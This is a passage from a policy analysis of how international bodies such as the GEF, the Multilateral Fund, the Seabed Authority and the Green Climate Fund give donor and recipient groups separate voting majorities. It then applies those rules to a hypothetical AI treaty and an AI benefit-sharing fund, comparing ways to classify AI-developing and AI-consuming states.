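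Some recipients gain from this choice. Small island states and the least developed countries have received 39 percent of the biodiversity fund's project money, which is above the fund's target. The fund also aims to reserve a quarter of the money for projects run by international financial institutions, and their share is 30 percent. Many of these institutions weight votes by shareholding, as the World Bank does. Money can therefore pass from a body where recipients have a veto to one where donors hold most of the votes.

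### Complaints under the biodiversity convention

Developing countries still find GEF money hard to obtain. At the May 2026 Council meeting, African representatives asked for more grants and simpler procedures. They warned that many of their countries lack the financial systems needed for blended finance, which combines public money with private investment. Brazil's delegate said requirements to raise money from other sources should not keep countries out, and China and India supported her. IPS reported these complaints in an article published with the GEF's support.

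Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity raised similar concerns in *Financial mechanism* (2025), a decision they adopted in Rome that February. They noted that some eligible countries had not yet received any help, including for updating their national plans. They also found that no country had proposed a project on the safety of genetically modified organisms in the first half of the 2022–2026 round, although the GEF had set money aside for this, and asked the GEF to find out why. Countries may have found the procedures too difficult or had other priorities.

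They also regretted that donors had not paid for a full study of how much money developing countries would need from the GEF in 2026–2030. Recipients in the ozone talks at least had an expert estimate to judge the final budget against, while recipients under the biodiversity convention went into the GEF round without a comparable figure.

Some developing countries want a biodiversity fund outside the GEF. Brazil and many African states called for one at the convention's 2022 conference in Montreal, but donors resisted, and the compromise was the separate fund inside the GEF. The 2025 decision still describes the GEF as serving the convention on an "interim and ongoing basis", more than 30 years after negotiators chose it as a temporary arrangement. In Rome, the members also agreed to work towards a permanent arrangement by 2028, but did not decide whether that would be the GEF, a new fund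 or both. They were still negotiating over finance at their October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, when governments announced their latest pledges to the GEF.

A new fund could give recipients more votes and simpler procedures, but donors would still decide how much to contribute. Even in the 2025 decision, the convention's members only "invited" developed countries to contribute to the GEF. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 board seats (Climate Funds Update, 2026) at the UN's loss and damage fund, which helps countries recover from climate disasters. Yet new pledges to that fund in 2025 came to only $16 million, bringing the total to $817 million. The board's composition may not explain the low pledges, since donors were also cutting back on funds where they have more control.

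### The case for letting donors decide

Donors answer that elected governments should not let other countries commit their taxpayers' money. The biodiversity convention lets its members decide periodically how much money is needed, but the United Kingdom declared when signing it in 1992 that this did not let them set the size of any country's contribution. Parliaments usually have to approve such spending. If a government were outvoted on a larger budget and its parliament then refused the money, the country's arrears would grow.

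But states accept some outside control over what they pay. The UN General Assembly can set its members' dues by a two-thirds vote, and a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote there. The Montreal Protocol also allows recipients and a bare majority of donors to adopt a budget that the other donors oppose. Donors accepted that rule in 1990, which suggests they were willing to let other donors commit their money, but not to let recipients do so alone.

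Parties disagree about how far the Protocol obliges donors to contribute. Under Article 10, contributions from non-Article 5 Parties "shall" finance the fund, while the treaty only encourages other Parties to contribute. But in 2023 some delegations questioned whether contributions were binding, which nearly prevented agreement on the $965 million budget, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35 parties adopt 1bn Multilateral Fund replenishment to implement Montreal Protocol* (2023).

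The taxpayer argument is strongest when the money is a gift. Under the ozone treaty, donors also owed the money in return for developing countries accepting legal limits on chemicals. Those limits run into the 2040s, but donors commit funding for only three years at a time. If donors pay less than compliance costs, recipients must make up the difference or miss their targets. Recipients therefore have good grounds to ask for a minimum level of funding that lasts as long as their obligations, even if donors keep the final say over anything above it.

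The biodiversity convention's members have considered a weaker safeguard. In 2025 they asked the GEF to look into pledges covering several years and a voluntary scale of contributions for the separate biodiversity fund. Such a scale would show what each donor might fairly be expected to pay and expose any shortfall, but it would not oblige donors to pay.

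## Where else have separate majorities been tried or proposed?

Several international bodies counted the votes of different groups of members separately before 1990, and others have adopted similar rules since. The rules differ in how members are grouped and how much support is needed from each group. Some require every group to approve a decision, while others only let a group block it, so a proposal can pass under one rule and fail under the other with the same votes.

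### Groups by trade and groups by wealth

International organisations for commodities such as coffee have divided their members into exporters and importers, who usually want different prices. In 2011, the coffee council's rule for choosing a director required 70 percent support in each group, so just over 30 percent of either group could have blocked an appointment.

Commodity organisations began weighting votes after the First World War, usually by how much each member exported or imported. Forethought explains that weighting suited them because they had narrow tasks and trade was easy to measure. Weighting gives large traders more power within their own group. Under a 70 percent rule with votes weighted by trade, an exporter with 35 percent of its group's votes could block a decision alone.

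Developing countries generally opposed weighted voting, but some supported it in commodity agreements. One likely reason is that most exporters of crops like coffee are developing countries, and rich importers had no votes in the exporters' separate count.

The UN Conference on Trade and Development, which developing countries set up in 1964, grouped its members politically rather than by what they traded. Forethought describes it as the first organisation to write such blocs into its voting rules. Members had a formal conciliation procedure for seeking a common position before a vote, but they never used it. The blocs instead reached agreement informally, much as donors and recipients later did in the two environmental funds.

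Giving groups equal numbers of votes protects each one less than requiring a majority in every group. The International Fund for Agricultural Development divided 1,800 votes equally among three groups: rich OECD countries, oil exporters and other developing countries, according to *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* (Wolfrum, 1995). If the fund decided by a simple majority of all the votes, any two groups could outvote the third, but they could not if it required a majority in each group.

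### The Seabed Authority's chambers

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. States created it in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and rewrote its voting rules in 1994, before it began work. The new rules divide most of the Authority's 36-member Council into four voting groups, called chambers. Membership in three of them depends on a state's economic interest in seabed minerals.

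The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) gives four seats to large consumers or importers of the kinds of minerals found in the seabed. Another four go to states chosen from the eight that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to major exporters that mine the same minerals on land. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. Rich countries among those 24 belong to no chamber.

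Countries' economic interests do not always follow their wealth. At least two of the exporters must be developing countries, and developing countries can also qualify as investors. Wolfrum notes that Cuba, India and South Korea had already registered as early investors in seabed mining. He expected members to vote more by their interest in mining than by regional bloc. An agreement on AI might also need to protect more than two interests, and a rule like this can do that.

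The fourth chamber was a compromise. Developing countries wanted a separate chamber for six seats reserved for special interests, such as those of island states and countries with large populations. Industrialised countries objected that developing countries already had enough votes to protect themselves. The negotiators put the six seats in the same chamber as the developing countries elected by region, which made the chamber larger and raised the number of members needed to block a decision. The U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994) gives a US government estimate of 11 members.

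The industrialised countries had more to fear from a plain two-thirds vote. Wolfrum expected developing countries to hold between 22 and 25 of the 36 seats, so they might have had the 24 votes needed to pass decisions on their own.

Sorting states by economic interest requires definitions that are open to dispute. A state counts as a large consumer if it accounts for more than 2 percent of world consumption, but Wolfrum points out that the agreement does not specify whether this means 2 percent of one mineral or an average across several. Officials can also measure consumption at different stages of processing. The Authority's Assembly, in which every member has a seat, must therefore list the states that qualify for each group. A state that qualifies for two groups can represent only one of them.

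### Approving a decision or merely not opposing it

If consensus fails, most of the Council's important decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any chamber can block them. A chamber does not have to approve a decision, so a tied vote within it does not block the decision.

The table shows the result of different votes among the four investors under this rule, assuming the proposal has two-thirds support in the whole Council and no other chamber objects. The last column shows the result if each chamber instead had to approve the proposal by a majority of its members present and voting.

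| Votes of the four investors | Chamber must not oppose | Chamber must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 yes, 1 no | Passes | Passes |
| 2 yes, 2 no | Passes | Fails |
| 4 abstain | Passes | Fails, on the natural reading |
| 1 yes, 3 no | Fails | Fails |

Under the existing rule, three investors can block a decision, while two could do so if the chamber had to approve it. The rule also counts silence in favour of a proposal, so a government that dislikes a decision but does not want to oppose it openly cannot stop it by abstaining.

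The Council reverses the rule when it considers a mining plan that its Legal and Technical Commission has recommended. The plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council's voting members reject it, including a majority in every chamber. If the Council takes no decision, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

If 34 of the Council's 36 members wanted to reject a plan and two investors wanted to keep it, the investors' chamber would be tied two to two. Without a majority for rejection in that chamber, the mining company would get its contract. The Commission decides by simple majority and had 15 members in the US government's account, so eight experts could have been enough to recommend the plan. Wolfrum notes that the Commission must judge applications only on technical, financial and legal grounds, a rule meant to keep politics out of its recommendations.

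Requiring every group's approval favors the outcome that applies when no decision passes. This makes spending harder in the Multilateral Fund, where the money stays unspent if donors and recipients disagree. It makes mining easier in the Seabed Authority, because a recommended mining plan goes ahead if the chambers disagree about rejecting it.

If the Commission recommends against a plan, the Council can still approve it under the ordinary rule, but a chamber can block the approval, which gives opponents of mining the advantage. The Commission's recommendation therefore determines which side needs the larger majority.

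Four kinds of decision need consensus, so one Council member can block them. These include the rules for mining, the sharing of its financial benefits and changes to the treaty's mining provisions. A conciliation committee must try to resolve the disagreement before an objection can defeat such a proposal.

A Council member cannot use this veto to delay mining indefinitely by refusing to agree on the rules. If a government whose company wants to mine asks the Council to finish the rules, the Council has two years to do so. If it misses that deadline, it must still consider a pending application and provisionally approve it under the treaty's general principles and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

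### Why the United States stayed outside

The original convention passed in April 1982 by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. President Reagan said that July that the countries that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 percent of the world's gross national product (Reagan Library, 1982).

Reagan accepted most of the convention, including its rules on navigation, and objected to the part on seabed mining. He thought its decision-making process gave the United States too small a role, but he also had other reasons. He argued that this part of the convention would discourage mining, fail to guarantee access for qualified companies and force them to transfer technology. He also objected that national liberation movements might share in the benefits and that amendments could bind the United States without its approval.

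Other industrialised countries also stayed away. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) counted 61 ratifications by July 1994, nearly all from developing countries. Later that month, the UN General Assembly adopted the revised mining rules by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. All the major industrialised countries, including the United States, signed the new agreement.

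Besides creating chambers, the new agreement dropped compulsory technology transfer and limits on production, and gave companies with existing US mining licences terms as good as those of earlier claimants. It guaranteed the United States a Council seat by reserving one for the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, even if another economy later overtakes it. Because amendments need consensus in the Council, the seat would give the United States a veto over them.

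President Clinton told the U.S. Senate in October 1994 that these changes met the American objections, and asked it to consent to ratification. Yet Forethought still listed the United States as outside the Authority in January 2026. Its note attributes the absence to the failure to adopt weighted voting. That explanation does not fit the documents from 1982 and 1994, which show that voting was one of several early complaints and that the US government considered it resolved by 1994.

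Opposition in the United States continued. Groves (2007), in *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, argued that the new agreement would not have satisfied Reagan. A voting rule can satisfy a country's negotiators without persuading the politicians who must ratify the treaty.

The United States did join a satellite organisation, Intelsat, in which it had to share some control. According to Forethought, the United States initially held more than half of the votes when Intelsat was founded in 1964, but key decisions also needed other members with at least 12.5 percent, which meant winning some European support. After 60 days, it could settle some of these matters, including budgets and launches, with 8.5 percent from other members and no European votes. It could have built a satellite system alone but wanted the prestige of an international one. The United States gave up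 much less control than it would have under an equal vote between groups, since nothing important could pass without its consent.

### The Green Climate Fund ends the single-country veto

The Green Climate Fund, a UN fund that helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, has a board with half its members from donor countries and half from recipients. The board at first made decisions by consensus and had no voting procedure for when consensus failed, so one member could stop a project that everyone else supported.

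Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* reports that the US member blocked a Chinese project in 2018, even though the United States had gone back on a $2 billion pledge. In 2017, the United Kingdom refused to support grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay. Devex quotes an explanation that the board had started approving projects before agreeing on basic policies, such as which projects were eligible and what share of the cost to pay. Some members then rejected projects because of their own governments' policies.

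In June 2026, the GEF Council approved projects over the objections of the United States. One possible reason is that the GEF had a voting rule to fall back on, which the Green Climate Fund lacked in 2018. But the two cases involved different projects and governments, so the voting rules may not explain the difference.

After a board meeting broke down in 2018, donors and some of the countries most exposed to climate change called for reform. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran resisted longest because they feared voting would put developing countries at a disadvantage. Recipients had less in common with each other than donors did, so donors might have found it easier to win over some recipients.

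The Green Climate Fund's board agreed on a voting procedure in July 2019. Third World Network reports that a decision needs the support of four-fifths of the members present and voting, and fails if at least four developed-country members or four developing-country members vote against it. The first proposal was for two-thirds, and the US member had asked for 75 percent. The fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* confirms that the board may use the procedure only as a last resort.

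On a board of 24 with 12 members from each side, the three thresholds would have worked as follows:

| Threshold | Votes needed | Votes a united group needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 16 | 4 of 12 |
| 75% | 18 | 6 of 12 |
| 80% | 20 | 8 of 12 |

An 80 percent threshold would prevent either group from deciding alone even if the rule did not mention groups. The group condition changes the result only when exactly four members vote no and all four belong to the same group, because the other 20 could otherwise pass the decision.

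This rule ended the single-country veto, but it is stricter than the Multilateral Fund's because a third of a group can block a decision, rather than a majority. Three governments that disagreed with the rest of their group, as Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran did in 2019, would need only one more recipient to join them to stop a decision.

Abstaining, however, is a weak way to object. If all 12 recipients voted for a project and all 12 donors abstained, every vote cast would be in favor, so the project would pass under the wording of the rule.

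The new procedure could not fix every cause of the fund's delays. The fund had paid out only 10 percent of its approved money in its first four years, compared with 26 percent for the GEF at the same stage. Joe Thwaites, a researcher at the World Resources Institute, attributed part of the delay to partner organisations such as the World Bank, which took three and a half years after accreditation to sign project deals.

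The board also continued to favor consensus. The Green Climate Fund's *Next steps in the event that a Board member is unable to* shows that the board later had to agree what to do if a member would not accept the result of a confidential ballot.

A high overall threshold can also protect both groups when their seats are unequal. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the loss and damage fund's board. On a board like this, a four-fifths rule would require 21 votes. A proposal backed by all 14 developing-country members would still need seven of the other 12, a bare majority. A proposal backed by all 12 would need nine of the 14. At full turnout, the rule would therefore guarantee a majority on each side without counting the groups separately.

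The rules that do mention groups differ in how much opposition it takes to block a decision:

| Body | What the rule requires of each group | Opposition within one group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee | A majority approves | 4 of 7 |
| Coffee council, choosing a director in 2011 | 70% approve | Just over 30% |
| Seabed Council, most important decisions | No majority opposes | 3 of 4 in the small chambers |
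| Seabed Council, rejecting a recommended mining plan | A majority approves the rejection | 2 of 4 in the small chambers |
| Green Climate Fund, on a board of 24 | Fewer than four oppose | 4 of 12 |

### Germany's plan for the World Bank

In 2003, Germany's development ministry proposed double-majority voting at the World Bank, where rich countries held most of the votes. A decision would need a majority of shareholders and a majority of developing countries. The ministry also wanted to increase the fixed number of votes each member receives, which would have raised developing countries' share from 40 to 43 percent. The double majority would have given them much more power than the extra votes, because together they could have blocked a decision.

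Germany limited the plan to decisions on projects and staffing. Finance and strategy would have stayed under the old rules. Jakobeit, whose 2004 paper examined the plan for the ministry, suggested that double majorities should cover general recruitment policies, pay and benefits, but not every appointment.

The Bank's board had 24 directors, and eight of them represented both industrialised and poorer countries. Spain, for example, shared a director with Venezuela, and Canada shared one with Jamaica and Guyana. Under the Bank's rules, a director had to cast all of a group's votes together. Jakobeit proposed that each of these eight cast two votes, one for their industrialised members and one for the others. Including the other 16 directors, there would be 13 votes on the industrialised side and 19 on the other, so a loan would need at least seven votes from the first side and ten from the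 second.

But he described the first count in two ways, as a majority of the 13 directors and as a majority of the Bank's ordinary votes, which depend on shareholdings. If each director counted once, the United States would have the same vote as the small countries that shared a director with Iceland had together. If votes still depended on shareholdings, the United States would keep its weight in the first count, and developing countries would gain a second count of their own. The United States would have had much less reason to oppose this second version.

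Some critics worried about the Bank's credit rating, which lets it borrow cheaply. Jakobeit replied that regional development banks already required special majorities of their regional members without apparent harm to their finances. The Inter-American Development Bank required one to increase its capital or choose its president, and regional members held 60 percent of the votes in the African Development Bank. His examples mostly concern ownership and leadership, so they are weak evidence of how lenders would react if borrowers could block individual loans. But Germany's plan left the Bank's finances under the existing rules, which is a stronger answer to the critics.

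More power for borrowers might not lead to better projects. Jakobeit acknowledged that directors from many developing countries mainly wanted to get controversial projects approved and did not welcome closer scrutiny. A double majority would let borrowers reject projects that donors imposed on them, but it would not make them examine projects their own governments wanted.

The biggest obstacle was that a permanent change needed an amendment to the Bank's founding articles, which the United States could have blocked alone. Jakobeit described the reaction to Germany's idea as lukewarm and thought many people did not understand how it would work. He recommended a two-year pilot followed by an evaluation, and believed shareholders could agree to the pilot without an amendment.

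The Bank did not adopt the plan. A pilot would have given developing countries only limited protection, because the existing voting rule would have remained in the Bank's articles. If rich countries disliked a result, they could have gone back to the ordinary vote, in which they held the majority.

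## Who would the two groups be in an agreement on AI?

The Montreal Protocol's Parties already had a list of developing countries when they gave donors and recipients separate majorities. An agreement on AI would first have to draw up a list separating AI-developing states, whose firms or institutes build the most capable models, from AI-consuming states, which mainly use AI built elsewhere. The United States is a developer on any sensible test and China on most, but the grouping of several other countries depends on the test. No existing treaty sorts states this way, so the thresholds and voting examples below are invented.

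### Five possible tests

The most direct way to divide countries into two groups is by where AI developers are based. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines "frontier AI states" as countries that host companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 these were mainly the United States and China, though companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up.

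Counting models gives a longer list of countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong with one each. Epoch AI, a research organisation, chooses the models for reasons such as record results or high citation rates. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. Britain's place on the list also depends on how ownership is treated, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

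A list based on computing capacity would be much shorter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer estimate based on customs records, finds that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. By that estimate, China would be right at the threshold if it were set at a tenth of the world total. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter describing the same data, puts China's share at less than 10 percent.

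Planned data centres could change this list. A tally on the data site Voronoi ranks the UAE second and Saudi Arabia third, with more than 23 million and 7 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. But the AI Index puts global capacity at 17.1 million, so the tally almost certainly includes unbuilt sites. Capacity is also a poor guide to who develops models, because the top developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

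A test based on chip production would bring in different countries. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. American firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung supply essential memory, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. According to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), the Dutch company ASML makes the advanced lithography machines used to make chips. China has its own chipmakers, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

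Officials would also have to decide whether to count a company where it has its headquarters or where it has its factories. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity. Swiss companies supply nine of them, but only one of the 137 has production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four have production or operations in Vietnam.

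Spending again favours the two largest powers. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $102 billion for China's major companies. On those figures, less than $230 billion is left for smaller firms and the rest of the world, so few other countries could reach a tenth of the total. The Gulf states are the most likely to do so. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes large projects by state-backed bodies in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

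Rates of AI use do not separate the two groups. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in early 2026. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 percent, behind the Netherlands and Taiwan. China, India and Kenya were outside the top 25. Italy, in 25th place, was at 30.2 percent. The share of a country's AI use that depends on foreign models would be a better test, but Microsoft's figures do not separate foreign products from domestic ones.

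| | Notable model in 2025 | A tenth of AI computing capacity | Leading AI chips, or key parts or machines for them | A tenth of AI infrastructure spending | Working-age people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes (50) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31.3% |
| China | Yes (30) | Borderline | Yes, on a small scale | Borderline | Not in top 25 |
| France | Yes (1) | No | No | Unlikely | 47.8% |
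| United Kingdom | Yes (1) | No | No | Unlikely | 42.2% |
| South Korea | Yes (5) | No | Yes | Unlikely | 37.1% |
| Netherlands | None listed | No | Yes | Unlikely | 42.1% |
| Taiwan | None listed | No | Yes | Unlikely | 31.8% |
| Gulf states | None listed | Only if planned sites count | No | Unclear | UAE 70.1%, Qatar 41.8% |
| India | None listed | No | No | Unlikely | Not in top 25 |
| Kenya | None listed | No | No | Unlikely | Not in top 25 |

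France and the United Kingdom count as developers only if the test is based on AI models, and the Netherlands and Taiwan only if it is based on chips. South Korea qualifies under either test. India and Kenya are consumers under both, although "consumer" is a crude label for them. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) found that the software-engineering communities of Kenya, Ethiopia and Rwanda were growing faster than those of any other country it studied. Many of these engineers may build products on other people's models, which a two-group rule would not account for.

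### Taiwan has the chips but no seat

Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It belongs to neither the Montreal Protocol nor the GEF, so the two funds offer no precedent for including it. An AI agreement negotiated through the UN would probably leave out Taiwan's government, which has the most direct authority over TSMC's factories.

If each state had one vote, Taiwan's absence would remove only one vote, but a weighted rule would cause much more trouble. Suppose votes were proportional to production of leading AI chips and Taiwan made 90 percent of them. If the total included Taiwan's share but Taiwan could not vote, no proposal could reach 60 percent, because a missing vote has the same effect as a no under the GEF's method. If China claimed the right to vote on Taiwan's behalf, it could block any proposal alone. If the total left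 Taiwan out, the countries that make the other tenth of the chips would hold all the votes.

According to the World Trade Atlas, a standard trade dataset records Taiwan's exports only under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified).

Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory, so other governments did not have to recognise it as a state. An AI agreement could likewise admit any territory that controls its own chip exports. China accepted this arrangement for trade but might refuse it for a technology with military uses. If China did refuse, Taiwan could promise to follow the agreement from outside, but it would have little reason to accept limits on its main industry without a vote on them.

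### Ten developers among 190 states

Suppose 190 states join an agreement that uses the Montreal formula, ten as developers and 180 as consumers. If every state votes, a decision needs two-thirds of the total, or 127 votes, including at least six developers and 91 consumers.

If the United States and China voted no but six of the other eight developers and 121 consumers voted yes, the decision would pass. The two countries host most of the world's AI computing power, but the formula protects developers as a group and gives each of them equal weight. To block the decision, the United States and China would need three other developers to join them.

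The group as a whole gains a lot of protection, because the 180 consumers could pass anything they liked under a plain two-thirds rule.

How much protection the two leading countries get depends on the length of the list:

| Developers on the list | Majority of the group | Developers who can block | Position of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Either can block alone |
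| 4 | 3 | 2 | They can block together |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | They need one more developer |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | They need three more developers |

A strict definition that admits only the United States and China therefore gives each a veto. The AI Index's count for 2025 includes six states, if Hong Kong's model is treated as China's, and neither country would have a veto in a group of that size. Negotiators who agree on the voting formula could still disagree about who can block a decision.

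### Votes weighted by computing capacity

Suppose the same 190 states use the GEF's formula, with computing capacity in place of financial contributions. A decision then needs the support of at least 114 states that together hold at least 60 percent of the capacity. If the United States has 72 percent, it can block any decision alone, because the other 189 states have only 28 percent.

The United States would also meet the capacity requirement alone. With 113 other states, it could pass a decision against China and every other major AI power. China, with about 10 percent of capacity, could not block a decision in the count by capacity even if every state except the United States joined it. It would need 76 other states to block the decision in the count by states.

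This result does not depend on which estimate of American capacity is right:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| AI computing power supplied since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI computing power supplied in the first half of 2026 | 78% | No figure |
| General computing capacity, 2026 | 46% | 21% |

Banyan Hill reports the 78 percent figure. The last row comes from Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer quoted in Li's *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). It is the least favourable to the United States but still puts the American share above 40 percent. Counting computing power by owner instead of location makes little difference, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. US Treasury Secretary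 Scott Bessent expects the American share of global computing power to reach 80 percent by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

The GEF can calculate its weights from payments its trustee has received. Nobody keeps an equivalent record of computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the Chinese total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but describes the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and China would have to admit having those chips to claim votes for them.

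Rented chips would also be hard to assign to one country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 China got about a fifth of its AI computing power from data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. If a Chinese company trains a model on American chips in Malaysia, the votes could go to the country that uses the chips, the one that hosts them or the one whose company owns them. A treaty would have to specify which, or the same chips could be counted more than once.

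The comparison with the GEF is also weak because GEF donors earn votes by giving money to a common fund, while a state with many data centres may have contributed nothing. Weighting votes by capacity might persuade the United States to join, but other countries would have less reason to think it had earned its veto.

### Why states would fight over the list

In the example with ten developers, five developers or 64 consumers can block a decision. By that rough measure, a developer's vote counts almost 13 times as much as a consumer's, which would give the UAE an obvious reason to seek a place on the list. The United States and China would have even stronger reasons to care who filled the other eight places, since either could block decisions with four reliable allies.

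Some states would rather be classed as consumers if developers had to pay into a fund or open their laboratories to inspectors. France might argue that producing one notable model a year does not make it a developer. China could point out that it is still an Article 5 Party under the ozone treaty and ask for similar treatment. As a consumer, China would need 63 other states to join it in blocking a decision, which might suit a government used to negotiating alongside developing countries.

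Some tests would be easy to manipulate. If one author were enough to credit a country with a model, a government could pay a foreign laboratory to add a researcher from its national institute to the team. Capacity is harder to fake, but a rich state could reach the threshold by building data centres for foreign companies.

The agreement would also need a safe way to change the list. If two-thirds of all members could reclassify a state, the consumers could move 11 of their own members into the developers' group, where the newcomers could outvote the original ten. Requiring the existing developers' consent would prevent this, but it would also let them keep rivals out. An independent panel could apply published criteria instead, although governments would argue over who sat on it.

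Governments already classify countries for AI purposes, but the classifications do not last long. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to American companies that meet reporting requirements. Members of a treaty would have to negotiate a change that the United States could make alone.

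### How often the list would need revising

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. A state that held 10 percent and added nothing for a year would fall to about 3 percent, so voting weights based on capacity would need updating at least once a year. In the GEF, a donor that stops paying loses voting weight only slowly.

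Model counts fluctuate for a different reason, which is that some countries release very few notable models. Britain and France had one each in 2025, so a year without one could remove either from the list. An annual review would repeatedly add and remove such countries, while a review every ten years would miss most changes. A compromise would be to review the list every two years and make it harder to leave than to enter. For example, a state might join after releasing three notable models within three years and leave only after three years without one. South Korea would qualify immediately on its 2025 figures, but France would have to wait.

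A fixed standard would also let in more states as the ability to build models spreads. If the standard stayed at the level of the best models of 2026, dozens of countries might eventually meet it, and a majority of "developers" would no longer protect those at the frontier. A moving standard, such as having a model no more than a year behind the best, would keep the group small, but it would also require an annual judgement of how far behind each model was, and votes would depend on the result.

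### Three groups or more

Dividing states into two groups would put the Netherlands with Kenya, although the Netherlands makes machines that leading chipmakers need and Kenya does not. Suppliers of chips and equipment stand to lose sales if an agreement restricts computing. States that host data centres want chips and investment from several sides. The Pacific Forum calls Malaysia a "compute neutral" whose choices will help determine whether American export controls work. Separate groups for suppliers and hosts would reflect these interests better, much as the Seabed Authority's chambers separate mineral importers, investors and exporters.

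But each extra group adds another possible veto, and a veto is easier to use in a small group. Suppose the suppliers were the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and every group had to approve a decision. Any two of the four could block it. Under the Seabed Authority's milder rule, a chamber blocks a decision only if a majority of its members oppose it, so blocking would take three. If Taiwan could not join, any two of the remaining three could block a decision under either rule. The Netherlands and South Korea could then block a decision together, which the United States and China could not do in the example with ten developers.

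Some countries would also fit into more than one group. South Korea is both a developer and a supplier, and the UAE hosts data centres while its companies try to build frontier models. The agreement could make them choose one group, as the Seabed Authority does, but they would have to bargain over that choice too. A separate group for the United States and China would avoid the problem for those two, but it would give each a veto.

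Extra groups would do less harm if each voted as a separate group only on its own subject. Decisions on chip controls could also require a majority of suppliers, and rules for data centres a majority of host states, while other decisions would need majorities of only the developers and the consumers. Members would then have to agree which subject a proposal belonged to, and a limit on computing power could belong to both chip controls and data centres.

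## Would the rule suit a fund or scheme for sharing the benefits of AI?

States could form two groups more easily in a scheme for sharing AI's benefits than in a general agreement on AI, because they would sort themselves into providers, which contribute resources, and recipients, which apply for them. France, for example, would only have to decide whether to contribute, not argue about whether it counts as a developer. How well a double majority would work depends on what the providers share, because governments control their own money but seldom own the best chips or models.

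### Money, machines, models and skills

Dennis and colleagues describe three broad options. States and companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money AI earns.

The resources include computing power, data and skilled people. States could pool computing power, as European states share equipment at the physics laboratory CERN, or pay for chosen developers to use commercial cloud services. They could also fund university partnerships and training centres, although trained people also need jobs at home if they are to stay. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

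Access to finished systems depends partly on price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise subscriptions, and companies could charge less in poorer countries or release models for anyone to download. These measures would do little for the third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access.

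Money is the most flexible option, since recipients can spend it on computing time, teachers or something unrelated to AI. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate all profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world economic output. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, argue that companies and states are more likely to accept and honour such commitments if they make them before the gains arrive. But world output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so at that threshold a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $1 trillion.

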